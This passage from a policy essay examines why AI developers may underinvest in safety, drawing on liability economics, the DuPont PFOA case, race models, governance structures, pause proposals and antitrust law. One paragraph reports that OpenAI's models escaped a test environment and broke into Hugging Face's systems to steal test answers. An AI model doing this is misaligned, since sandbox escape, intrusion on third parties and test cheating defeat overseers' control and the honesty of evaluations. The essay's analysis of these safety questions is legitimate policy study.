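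The problem also depends on the kind of liability. Under strict liability a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, whereas under negligence it pays only if it took less than due care. Shavell proves that negligence gives a company with few assets a stronger reason to be careful, because it escapes liability entirely if it meets the standard. Suppose courts in the example set due care at $3.0 billion of spending and always catch a company that spends less. If the company spends only $1.1 billion, it keeps a 0.33% chance of losing $300 billion, an expected loss of $1.0 billion. Its total expected cost is then $2.1 billion, which is less than the $3.0 billion for due care, so it chooses to be negligent. It would meet the standard only if it had more than about $740 billion to lose, and under strict liability it would need the full $2,000 billion before it spent as much.

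Strine nevertheless wants strict liability for AI, at least at first. He thinks victims cannot be expected to prove that an AI system behaved unreasonably, and that a company's ignorance of how its system works should never excuse it. His rule would make liability more likely, but Shavell's result concerns companies that are already likely to be held liable and lack the money to pay. For those cases, Strine would pass liability up the chain of ownership until it reaches a company with enough capital, and would make individual investors pay if no such company exists. This would matter most for a developer owned by a larger company, as Google is by Alphabet, because a parent company does not normally owe its subsidiary's debts.

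### Why insurance may not fill the gap

Lawmakers often deal with judgment-proof companies by making them buy insurance. The company then pays an annual premium that reflects the harm it might do, including harm it could not afford to compensate. It has little reason to buy this cover voluntarily, because much of the premium would cover losses it would otherwise escape. That share would be 70% for Shavell's man with $30,000 and 85% for the AI company in the example. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines such insurance for frontier AI. It points to strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect in environmental liability and finds that compulsory insurance can help there.

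Compulsory insurance makes companies more careful only if insurers can tell careful companies from careless ones and set their premiums accordingly. If insurers can't, insurance gives companies less reason to be careful, as Shavell (2005) shows in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. An insurer can check whether a factory has sprinklers, but would find it much harder to judge whether a developer's tests would catch a model that behaves well only during testing. Lawmakers could instead require a minimum level of assets, but Shavell notes that this may shut out companies whose activities are worthwhile, and no AI developer could set aside $2,000 billion.

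The insurers may not have enough money either. Anthropic warned in its prospectus, in a passage Nolan quotes, that perhaps no single insurer, and potentially not even "the insurance industry in the aggregate", would have the capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Companies have reasons to overstate risks in a prospectus, since a warning protects them if investors later sue, but Anthropic has no obvious reason to exaggerate this one in particular. Its reasoning is also sound, because insurers can cover many separate house fires only when the fires seldom happen together, and a single AI disaster could produce all its claims at once. If insurers in the example could offer $100 billion of cover and observe the company's care perfectly, the certainty of being held liable would raise its safety spending to about $1.4 billion, still less than half of what society would want.

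### DuPont and the price of an incinerator

Shapira and Zingales illustrate the argument with DuPont, which used a chemical called PFOA, or C8, to make Teflon. From 1951 to 2013, DuPont released PFOA from its West Virginia plant into the air, the ground and the Ohio River. They chose DuPont partly because it was, in theory, an unlikely offender. It was old, rich and respected, with a distinguished board and a reputation for looking after its neighbours.

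By 1984 DuPont knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down and built up in human blood. In the early 1980s it monitored seven pregnant workers who handled PFOA, and two of their babies were born with eye and nostril defects. Employees then quietly collected tap water from nearby towns and found PFOA in it. In May 1984 the heads of DuPont's business units met to choose between giving up the chemical, incinerating the waste and carrying on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they carried on, and the company later more than doubled its production.

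Lawsuits later brought thousands of internal documents to light. From these, Shapira and Zingales estimated what each choice was worth in 1984, after discounting later sums to that year:

- DuPont's profits from continuing to use PFOA: about $1.1 billion.
- The incinerator, at $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run: $18.8 million.
- Harm to the neighbours' health: at least $369 million.
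- The legal penalties that DuPont eventually paid: about $100 million.

The health figure is deliberately low. It covers only 70,000 people in the six nearest water districts and six diseases that an independent panel of scientists had linked to PFOA, and it excludes environmental damage. The incinerator was the best choice for society because its cost was about a twentieth of the cost of the harm.

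For DuPont's stockholders the choice was less clear. The company paid roughly $1.1 billion in settlements and fines, but the largest payment, about $670 million, came in 2017. At the paper's 9.8% interest rate, a dollar due in thirty-three years is worth less than five cents today, so discounting reduces the $1.1 billion to $100 million. Spending $18.8 million to avoid a $100 million penalty pays only if the chance of the penalty is above 19%. The paper argues that the executives could hardly have put it that high, and concludes that polluting may well have maximised shareholder value.

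They support this by listing four pieces of bad luck for DuPont and pointing out that, even if each had a 50% chance, all four together would have had a chance of only about 6%. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the neighbours' case through a family connection. DuPont's own lawyers had written frank emails without realising that the other side could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people sue for medical monitoring before they fell ill. And the neighbours' lawyers spent $70 million of settlement money on a huge health study instead of sharing it out.

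This calculation understates DuPont's risk because it counts only the chance of being caught in this particular way, and other lawyers, leaks or studies might also have exposed the company. The 19% threshold also leaves out any loss of reputation. If the executives had expected that loss to be as large as the legal penalties, the threshold would have fallen to about 9%. Shapira and Zingales acknowledge that the documents contain no clear evidence of a conscious decision to harm people. The science was uncertain in 1984, although DuPont helped keep it uncertain. When its scientists asked for money in 1991 to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

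The law already required companies to report substantial risks from their chemicals, and DuPont later paid $16.5 million for failing to disclose information. But the company largely controlled what regulators knew. It had set its own limit of one part per billion for PFOA in the community's water, and when tests showed more than that, it raised the limit to 150 parts per billion. DuPont's neighbours did not know that a limit existed. An AI developer can also loosen its own danger thresholds, but California requires it to do so publicly.

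DuPont could afford to pay its victims, so its case provides no evidence about how judgment-proof companies behave. Secrecy and delay protected the company. A sudden AI catastrophe might reach the courts within a year or two, so delay would do little to reduce the penalty's present value, but the harm could exceed everything the developer owned. Slow harms from AI, such as a gradual loss of skill among doctors who rely on it, seem more like the harms in DuPont's case.

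### Whether reputation can do the work of rules

Defenders of corporate self-restraint reply that a company can suffer for harming people even if no court punishes it. It may lose customers, staff and investors, and its managers may struggle to find other jobs. Shapira and Zingales accept this if four conditions hold: someone must discover the harm, someone must spread the news, people must believe it, and enough of those who deal with the company must care enough to leave.

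The last condition often fails when the harm falls on strangers. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) compared the fall in companies' market value after environmental violations with the legal penalties they faced. The two were similar in size, so little of the fall can be attributed to lost business. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) confirmed the result and found much the same in newer data. Customers who are cheated have a direct reason to leave, but those who learn that a supplier has polluted a river elsewhere may keep buying because they like the price.

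Managers can also escape damage to their own reputations. By 2003, when the press began to cover PFOA seriously, nineteen of DuPont's twenty-nine board members from 1984 had died or retired. Chad Holliday, who ran DuPont for most of the 2000s, went on to chair Bank of America and Shell, and both companies praised his commitment to sustainability.

Shapira and Zingales conclude that reputation constrains companies best when harm is immediate, concentrated and certain. If an AI agent wiped a well-known customer's files, the harm would meet these conditions, and the developer would probably fix the fault within days without a regulator's help. A model that slightly raised the risk of fraud for millions of people would not meet them, because the harm would be spread out and uncertain. A catastrophe would be visible, but reputational damage can cost a company no more than it is worth, and the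 same cap applies to liability.

### Safety as a selling point

Some buyers will pay for safety before anything has gone wrong. A bank, for example, wants a model that keeps its data private, follows instructions and doesn't invent figures. Developers can profit from working on all of these, and methods that make a model obey its user may also make it less likely to act against other people. Developers would therefore spend some money on safety even if no rule required it.

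But customers pay mainly for their own protection. A bank gains little if its supplier's model refuses to help a stranger design a virus, and it cannot easily check whether the model would reliably refuse. In the worked example, the chance of an accident is 0.67% at the company's preferred level of spending and 0.05% at society's preferred level. A company spending at either level would very probably have no accidents, so a buyer could not tell from its record which level it had chosen.

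Customers may even want fewer restrictions. Anthropic refused to let the American government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the department's designation in September. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or abandon purchases, whatever the courts finally decide. The refusal may also have won Anthropic some admirers, but no one has shown that they spend as much as the customers it could lose.

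### Looking further ahead

Another reply is that critics confuse shareholder value with this year's profit. On the "win-win" view, a company that treats society well will do better in the long run because it will attract better staff, more loyal customers and cheaper finance. A developer that expects to be in business for decades should worry more about a scandal, and the harsh laws that might follow, than about losing a month's sales.

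Self-interest gives a company reason to prevent harm that would come back to it within a period its investors care about. A developer would therefore fix a fault that might bring down its next product, or hold back a model that would probably cause an embarrassing accident within the year. Fear of harsh new laws also restrains companies, but it is a fear of enforcement, so it fits the argument that they follow only enforceable rules.

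Taking a long-term view does little to deter a company from causing harm when other people bear the costs. Shapira and Zingales calculated whether polluting was profitable for a long-term stockholder in DuPont, even assuming that the executives foresaw every legal payment through 2017. They found that it still could be. The incinerator would have looked like the more profitable choice only if the executives had discounted the future less or thought they were more likely to be caught.

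### Managers with other aims

The argument is weakest where it assumes that the people in charge care only about money. Armstrong grants that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is sincere about preventing harm, but he calls Amodei's words "just noise" because investors will sack a leader who strikes a balance they dislike. Investors could not easily sack Amodei, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. On other matters, a company owned by Anthropic's founders holds 50.1% of the votes, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The quarrel with the government is also some evidence that the founders will accept a commercial loss to keep a restriction that no law required.

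Managers' consciences could in principle prevent the harms that every other restraint misses, because a person can decide not to risk a stranger's life without waiting for proof, publicity or a defendant who can pay. At DuPont, the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but the heads of the business units made the decision, and share options and earnings-based bonuses rewarded directors and executives for profit. DuPont turned down an incinerator that would have cost $1 million a year, when the product was earning at least $100 million.

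*Artificial Intelligence* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2025) predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will undergo "amoral drift", Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term for market pressure weakening a company's social purpose. It predicts that the pressure will come from people and firms with large stakes in the companies' future profits, even where ordinary shareholders have little power. Founders with secure voting control can ignore a stockholders' meeting, but they still need engineers who hold shares and partners who supply computing power.

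## How competition and the need for capital limit a willing board

A developer's directors may want to do more for safety than would maximize profit, and may have an honest business reason on record, so that no stockholder could successfully sue them. They would still depend on customers, investors and engineers, all of whom can go elsewhere. A rival may take the company's sales while it delays a release. Investors may then refuse to fund its next training run, staff whose savings are in its stock may leave, and a buyer or a new chief executive may reverse the directors' decision.

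### Two companies with untested models

Suppose two companies, A and B, have each finished a model and can release it now or test it for another 90 days. The market is worth $10 billion in profit (all figures here are illustrative). If the companies release on the same day, they split the profit equally, but if one releases 90 days before the other, it gets $9 billion. Every release without the extra testing also costs both companies an expected $1 billion each, because an accident would frighten customers away from the whole industry and bring harsher laws.

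| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A: $5 billion; B: $5 billion | A: $0; B: $8 billion |
| A releases | A: $8 billion; B: $0 | A: $3 billion; B: $3 billion |

Whatever B does, A earns $3 billion more by releasing, and the same is true for B. So both release and earn $3 billion each, although they would have earned $5 billion each if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the frontier developers.

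An agreement to wait helps only if each company can check on the other, since each would gain $3 billion by breaking it in secret. Suppose that the value of a head start is proportional to its length, and that a company releases its own untested model as soon as it discovers that the other has cheated. The cheating company earns $3 billion plus about $44 million for each day of its head start, which exceeds the $5 billion from waiting only if the breach stays hidden for more than 45 days. Inspectors who would notice a breach within a month could therefore deter cheating without any fine. If a breach could stay hidden for the full 90 days, the fine would have to exceed $3 billion, or $6 billion if the inspectors had only an even chance of ever proving it.

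A law could have the same effect. Being first is worth $4 billion to each company, so both would wait if the law made each expect its own untested release to cost it more than that.

The table leaves out harm to outsiders, and a board that gave such harm full weight might wait even without an agreement. If each untested release did an expected $5 billion of harm to other people, that would outweigh the $3 billion A gains by releasing. But if A waited while B released, A would have earned nothing and B $8 billion by the time A next asked investors for money.

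### More rivals and better information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a race to build the first very powerful AI changes when there are more competitors or when they know more about each other. Each of *n* teams has a skill level *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

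Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s·e to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have a probability of 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when s·e/µ = 1/n, which gives the safety level that every team chooses:

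s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

Safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises. If the teams know one another's skill, the most skilled team wins and sets its safety at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the enmity between teams. At that level, the second team no longer gains by cutting its own safety to catch up. The leader can therefore take only as many precautions as its lead allows.

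The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

| | No team knows any skill level | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that knows it is behind has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to hurry. Adding teams raises the risk in every column. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking. The winner of a larger field is then more likely to be skilled enough not to cut corners. The effect is small. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

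In the same formulas, halving how much each precaution slows a team has the same effect as doubling µ. With two teams and e = 1, it lowers the three risks from 50%, 67% and 67% to 0%, 33% and 42%. Research that makes safe models faster or cheaper should therefore reduce the risk even if every company keeps racing, unless companies respond by attempting more dangerous models, a choice that the race model leaves out.

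The percentages are not forecasts, because real developers release several models a year and more than one stays in business, so being first is worth less than in a race with a single winner. Laws and customers also constrain them. But the role of enmity carries over well to companies. If a rival's success would wipe out a company's stock, a board that serves only its stockholders has an *e* close to 1, while a board that mainly wants AI to go well has a lower *e* because it would be content for a careful rival to win.

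### Paying for the next model

A developer that falls behind pays more for its capital. If it is worth $200 billion and needs $20 billion for its next model, it must give new investors about 9% of its shares. If a delay halves its value, it must give them about 17%. Existing owners bear this extra dilution on top of the lost sales, and the dilution recurs with each new model.

OpenAI tried to raise money from investors without adopting their aims. It began as a nonprofit funded by donations, then sold stakes in a for-profit subsidiary whose investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Under this generous cap, Microsoft's $13 billion investment could have returned up to $1.3 trillion, according to the *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025). OpenAI still found the arrangement inadequate and cited the cost of developing the technology to justify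 moving to a more ordinary for-profit structure.

According to Matteo Gatti's 2024 review for Jotwell, the law professor Roberto Tallarita argues that a company whose contracts truly stopped it from pursuing profit would raise much less money than one that left the matter vague. Investors could fund a cautious board's competitors instead of arguing with the board, and the cautious company would no longer be able to train the most capable models.

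Anthropic is a partial counterexample. It raised enormous sums even though trustees with no financial stake in the company choose most of its directors, and its value was approaching $1 trillion by June 2026. Either its investors think caution is good for business, or they don't expect the trustees to cost them much. Its fundraising fits both explanations, so it doesn't show how investors would react to a long, expensive delay.

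### Takeovers and amoral drift

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) describe how the threat of a takeover bid pushes a board that wants to run a "clean" company into running a "dirty" one, even if most of its stockholders would prefer clean. They call this effect "amoral drift."

Suppose a company is worth $100 a share if it is careful and $150 if it is careless. A bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for every share and announces that if he wins a majority, he will force out the remaining stockholders at $110. A stockholder with a conscience would vote against him. But she has to decide whether to sell, and her small holding will almost never determine the outcome. If she sells and the bid fails, she has $120 and can buy her share back for $100. If she sells and it succeeds, she has $120 instead of $110. So she sells, as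 does everyone else, and the bidder makes $30 a share by running the company carelessly. A board that foresees this may become careless first to keep its job.

No bidder does the reverse, because making a careless company careful would mean paying at least $150 for shares that would then be worth $100.

Hart and Zingales note that this kind of bid has largely disappeared in the United States. Delaware's courts have made the low second price difficult or impossible to use, and poison pills in effect force a bidder to hold a vote. Hart and Zingales think some drift remains because directors believe, mistakenly in their view, that they must maximise shareholder value. Laster's account of Delaware law is closer to the directors' belief than to Hart and Zingales's view.

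Hostile bids are an even smaller threat to most frontier developers, whose founders or trustees hold the decisive votes. In February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, rejected the offer at once. But a competitor can get much of what it wants from a developer by hiring its engineers, and a poison pill can't stop them from resigning. Tallarita (2023), in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, applied the idea of amoral drift to OpenAI after Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and his staff during the board crisis of November 2023. Gatti explains that hiring them would have been like buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders.

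### Employees and suppliers who own stock

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls a worker or supplier with a large stake in a company's future profits a "superstakeholder". An ordinary salaried employee wants a stable employer, since she may lose her job if the company fails and gains little if it booms. Owning stock gives her a reason to favor growth over stability. In February 2024, OpenAI's employees could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Skilled AI developers also have little reason to fear unemployment, so risky decisions threaten them less than they threaten most workers.

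Unlike outside investors, these people can cripple the company by leaving. Microsoft was in a similar position because it both invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing power. Altman said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers.

The chapter concludes that AI companies "may have solved for the wrong variable" by weakening shareholders. They protected their boards from stockholders' votes and lawsuits, then gave stock to the people they most needed to keep. They had little choice, because a young company seldom has the cash to pay such people without stock.

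The chapter considers two remedies. A company could make the number of shares that employees receive depend on its safety record. But such awards usually run for three years, while some dangers may take much longer to appear, and someone with no stake in the result would have to measure safety. The company could instead pay staff in cash raised by selling bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals, but few investors would buy them. The chapter ends by warning citizens who take the risks seriously not to rely on private arrangements to manage them.

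Its argument relies heavily on the OpenAI crisis, and its account of what happened there is admittedly speculative. More recent evidence is mixed. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers, many of them presumably stockholders, publicly asked for the means to slow the industry down, so owning stock does not determine what employees want. But they asked only for tools that could make a coordinated slowdown possible later, which would harm their own employer's position much less than waiting alone. Anthropic's listing in November also gave the company the dispersed outside stockholders whom Hart and Zingales had in mind, and its staff can now see the same day how a delay affects their savings.

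In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter argue that OpenAI and Anthropic let self-appointed guardians decide how much of the investors' profit to sacrifice. The one precedent they know of is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's under Unilever, where they think the guardians harmed both the investors and the mission. If investors come to fear the same outcome at AI companies, they will pay less for shares in companies with such guardians, which would make it harder for boards that want to be careful to raise capital.

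### Whether shareholders would choose safety themselves

Hart and Zingales want companies to remain accountable to shareholders and to serve their welfare, which includes moral concerns as well as money. People who pay extra for an electric car because they worry about pollution may want the companies they own to behave the same way.

Milton Friedman argued that a company should make money and let its owners do good with it. Hart and Zingales accept this for charity, because a stockholder can give away a dividend as easily as the company could have donated the money. They reject it where profit and damage come from the same act. A stockholder who dislikes mass shootings achieves more if Walmart stops selling high-capacity magazines than if she spends her share of the profit campaigning for gun control. Releasing an AI model's weights is a clear case, since a stockholder can't use her dividend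 to recall a model that anyone can download.

They propose that shareholders vote on such choices, and they give a rule for how each would vote. Let λ be the weight that a shareholder gives to harm suffered by others, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as her own money). She votes for the careful option if

λ > (profit given up) ÷ (harm avoided)

Suppose a 90-day delay would cost a company $300 million and spare outsiders an expected $2 billion of harm. A shareholder would support it if she gave other people's losses more than 15% of the weight she gave her own. Many people probably give them that much weight. *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) observes that shareholders sometimes press companies for environmental and social measures that may reduce their market value.

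Competition can even make such a vote easier to win. Suppose a company sells 10 million subscriptions at $10 each. Each costs $8 to provide carefully or $6 carelessly, and carelessness does $40 million of harm. Care reduces the owners' profit by $20 million, so they need a λ above 0.5 to choose it. If a price war cuts the price to $7, a careful company would lose money and have to close. Its owners would then give up only the $10 million they could have earned carelessly, so they would need a λ above 0.25. Hart and Zingales add that managers and workers would fight to keep the company open. A careless rival might also take over its customers and cause the same harm, so the owners would have to ask whether an act is acceptable because somebody else would otherwise do it.

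Owners with diversified portfolios also have a financial reason to prefer caution. An investor who holds equal shares of A and B in the payoff table cares about their combined profit, which is $10 billion if both wait, $8 billion if one waits and $6 billion if both release. She would want A to wait even if B did not, because the sales A lost would go to B. Hart and Zingales share Kahan and Rock's concern that companies run for such owners would compete less.

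Diversified owners' votes on safety would depend on what else they own. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market's value now depends on expectations about AI, so a general slowdown would cost the typical investor a great deal. She would gain if the slowdown prevented a disaster that wrecked the economy, but not if it prevented harm to people whose losses don't affect stock prices. She also gains nothing when sales go to a Chinese developer outside her portfolio. Diversified owners are therefore likely to support precautions against catastrophe, especially cheap ones that apply to every company, and less likely to support a long delay for other reasons.

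Ordinary savers would seldom get the chance to decide. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Anthropic's founders can outvote everyone else on most matters at their companies. Fund managers cast most ordinary savers' votes, and many managers believe they must maximise financial value. Under *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Delaware directors have no duty to pursue their investors' wider portfolio interests on their own initiative.

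### The calls for a coordinated slowdown in 2026

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark proposed a way out of the dilemma. They warned of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, and reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its systems in May. They thought the world should have the option of slowing down. If developers could verify one another's conduct, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided others at or near the frontier did the same.

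This is a prediction about Anthropic's behaviour, not a binding commitment, and it requires nothing of the company until somebody builds the means of verification. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for its stock market listing only days before. But the condition is reasonable, because it describes the agreement under which A and B would both wait.

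Favaro and Clark also explained that verification is difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and its ingredients have many other uses. Anyone who kept training in secret could take the lead from those who stopped. Well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and the agreement would have to state what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide whether those conditions had been met. Arms-control treaties have solved similar problems, but only after decades of work. The outcome in the payoff table depended on catching a breach within 45 days.

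In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. A week later employees of several developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) stressed in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement did not ask any company to slow down now.

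Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the names with staff numbers on LinkedIn and found that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. The senior names matter more than these percentages, but most employees had not signed, and xAI was conspicuously absent.

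In September 2026, five sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois safety laws called on developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, with outsiders to verify it (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). They did not want to wait for governments, which they expected to move too slowly.

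### Whether a company can simply stop

Some critics think that talk of coordination excuses companies from doing what they could do alone. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compared AI to a bridge that the authorities would close at once if experts disagreed about whether it was likely to collapse. The programmer Jeremy Howard, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, suggested that the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research while letting everyone else use it. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stay where it was.

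Howard's proposal would work only briefly if a single company followed it. That company's competitors would use the best model to build a better one, and the new leader would have to accept the same restriction. So the proposal needs an agreement too. Howard does not want a slowdown. He was arguing that Anthropic's conduct did not match its words.

Favaro and Clark concede that a company could pause on its own immediately, but think this would accomplish much less, because it would mainly change which company was ahead. Past experience gives their view some support. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, asked every developer to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the open letter, but no developer paused.

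A company can wait alone, but not for much longer than its lead if it wants to stay ahead. With a two-month lead, it can test for two months and still be first, just as the leader in the race model can use its lead to work on safety. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, and OpenAI did so without an agreement. A leader that stopped and published the evidence that had alarmed it might also persuade governments and rivals to act, which a quiet delay could not do.

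### The antitrust obstacle

Even developers that wanted to agree to a pause and could verify it might break the law by doing so. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But they ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output without considering any justification, and a joint pause is in form an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

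A court that did hear the justification might still reject it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might treat frontier AI differently, since the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who are not customers. But a company's lawyers would have to weigh that possibility against the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

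The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing*, propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops the relevant work and tells the others, who stop similar work until adequate safeguards are in place. Felstead compares three ways of doing this:

- If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is little legal risk, but no company can count on the others.
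- If each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor who can trigger a pause, the arrangement is easier to defend, though a court might still see an agreement between competitors behind it.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with one another, they risk automatic condemnation.

The obligations, inspections and penalties that would make a pause work would also give a plaintiff the evidence needed to prove an unlawful agreement. The framework that Bores and colleagues want would have all the features of the riskiest version, and a joint statement by legislators does not protect it from federal antitrust law. If the employees' request to Washington led to a binding rule, it would remove much of this difficulty, because a company that obeys such a rule is not conspiring with its competitors.

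The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors. Felstead hopes the guidance will explain when courts should weigh a safety pause on its merits. A statute requiring developers to stop at specified danger thresholds would remove most of the problem. He considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

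## The moral case for duties beyond the law

A developer's board may have the legal power to delay a risky model, and the company may have enough money to survive the delay. Whether the board ought to delay is a moral question that company law and economics do not settle. A developer has a moral duty beyond compliance to take a precaution when no binding rule requires it but omitting it would wrong somebody.

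A duty beyond the law differs from prudence and charity. Suppose three companies each give up $300 million. The first delays a model for 90 days to protect its brand, which is prudence, and it would release the model at once if the delay were no longer profitable. The second gives the money to a children's hospital, which is charity, and the hospital would have had no grounds for complaint if the company had given nothing. The third delays its model because the model might help someone poison a city's water supply. If the company owes the city's residents this delay, releasing the model early would wrong them, even if nobody poisoned the water and the company made a fortune.

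### Friedman's case against such duties

Friedman (1970) argues in *A Friedman doctrine* that executives have no duties beyond the law while they are at work. He describes an executive as an employee of the stockholders, who must run the company as the stockholders wish, which generally means making as much money as possible. An executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires and the company's interests justify is, in Friedman's view, spending other people's money. The money is the stockholders' if profits fall, the customers' if prices rise and the workers' if wages fall, and any of them could have chosen to spend it on reducing pollution themselves.

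Friedman compares an executive's spending of company money on social goals to taxation. The executive decides whom to tax, by how much and for what purpose, although nobody elected him and no legislature or court checks him. He may also spend the money badly, since running a company teaches him little about how to stop inflation or what share of the cost his own stockholders should bear. Friedman expects the reply that some problems are too urgent to wait for politics. He answers that people who say this have failed to persuade a majority and want to get their way undemocratically.

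The argument is strong when applied to AI developers. If a chief executive holds back a model that could speed up medical research because she fears its effect on society, she is deciding for millions of people who might have chosen differently.

Friedman also held that executives pursuing profit must follow society's basic rules, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom", and must compete without deception or fraud. According to the *Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal*'s *Book Reviews*, both defenders and critics often miss this and think the theory permits anything legal that makes money. Friedman is partly responsible for the mistake, because his famous closing sentence mentions open competition and honesty but leaves out ethical custom. He also allowed exceptions to the pursuit of profit. A sole proprietor may spend his own money on good causes. Owners may also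 set up a corporation for another purpose, such as running a hospital, and its managers should then serve that purpose.

How much Friedman would ask of an AI developer therefore depends on society's ethical customs. Most societies have a settled custom against endangering strangers for gain, but none about how long to test a language model.

The comparison with taxation works well when a company pays to solve a problem it did not cause, such as inflation, but badly when the company causes the problem. A factory that stops poisoning a river takes nothing from its stockholders that they had a right to keep. Friedman praises the market because "no individual can coerce any other" and everyone who takes part has agreed to do so, but the people downstream have not agreed to anything. He accepts that some matters need a political decision, and he would leave pollution to the government, but he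 does not explain why a company may go on harming people until the government decides.

### Stakeholders

R. Edward Freeman, an American management scholar, gave stakeholder theory its standard form in 1984. A stakeholder is anyone who can affect a company's pursuit of its aims or is affected by it, including workers, customers, suppliers, neighbours and investors. The moral version of the theory holds that a company's decisions affect all these people and that their interests matter for their own sake, not just as a means to profit. On this view, managers must therefore give those interests weight even when doing so makes stockholders worse off.

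The size of modern companies supports the theory. Rauterberg (2016), in *The Corporation's Place in Society*, writes that the public corporation is replacing the state as the most important institution in wealthy capitalist societies. It is hard to treat such an institution as a private arrangement between some owners and their employee.

Critics of stakeholder theory object that a manager who must answer to everyone can't be held accountable by anyone. A frontier model might give a patient a better diagnosis, put a translator out of work and help a criminal defraud a pensioner. Stakeholder theory requires the board to weigh all three effects but doesn't specify how much each should count, so the board could defend almost any decision. Supporters can reply that some claims plainly outweigh others, as a bystander's life outweighs a customer's convenience. That is true, but the ranking comes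 from a belief about how bad each harm is. Stakeholder theory establishes that outsiders count, but determining what a company owes them requires another principle.

### Profiting from gaps in the law

The philosopher Joseph Heath derives a duty from premises that most admirers of Friedman would accept:

1. Society lets companies pursue profit, and even lets them ruin their competitors, because competition in a well-functioning market benefits people generally.
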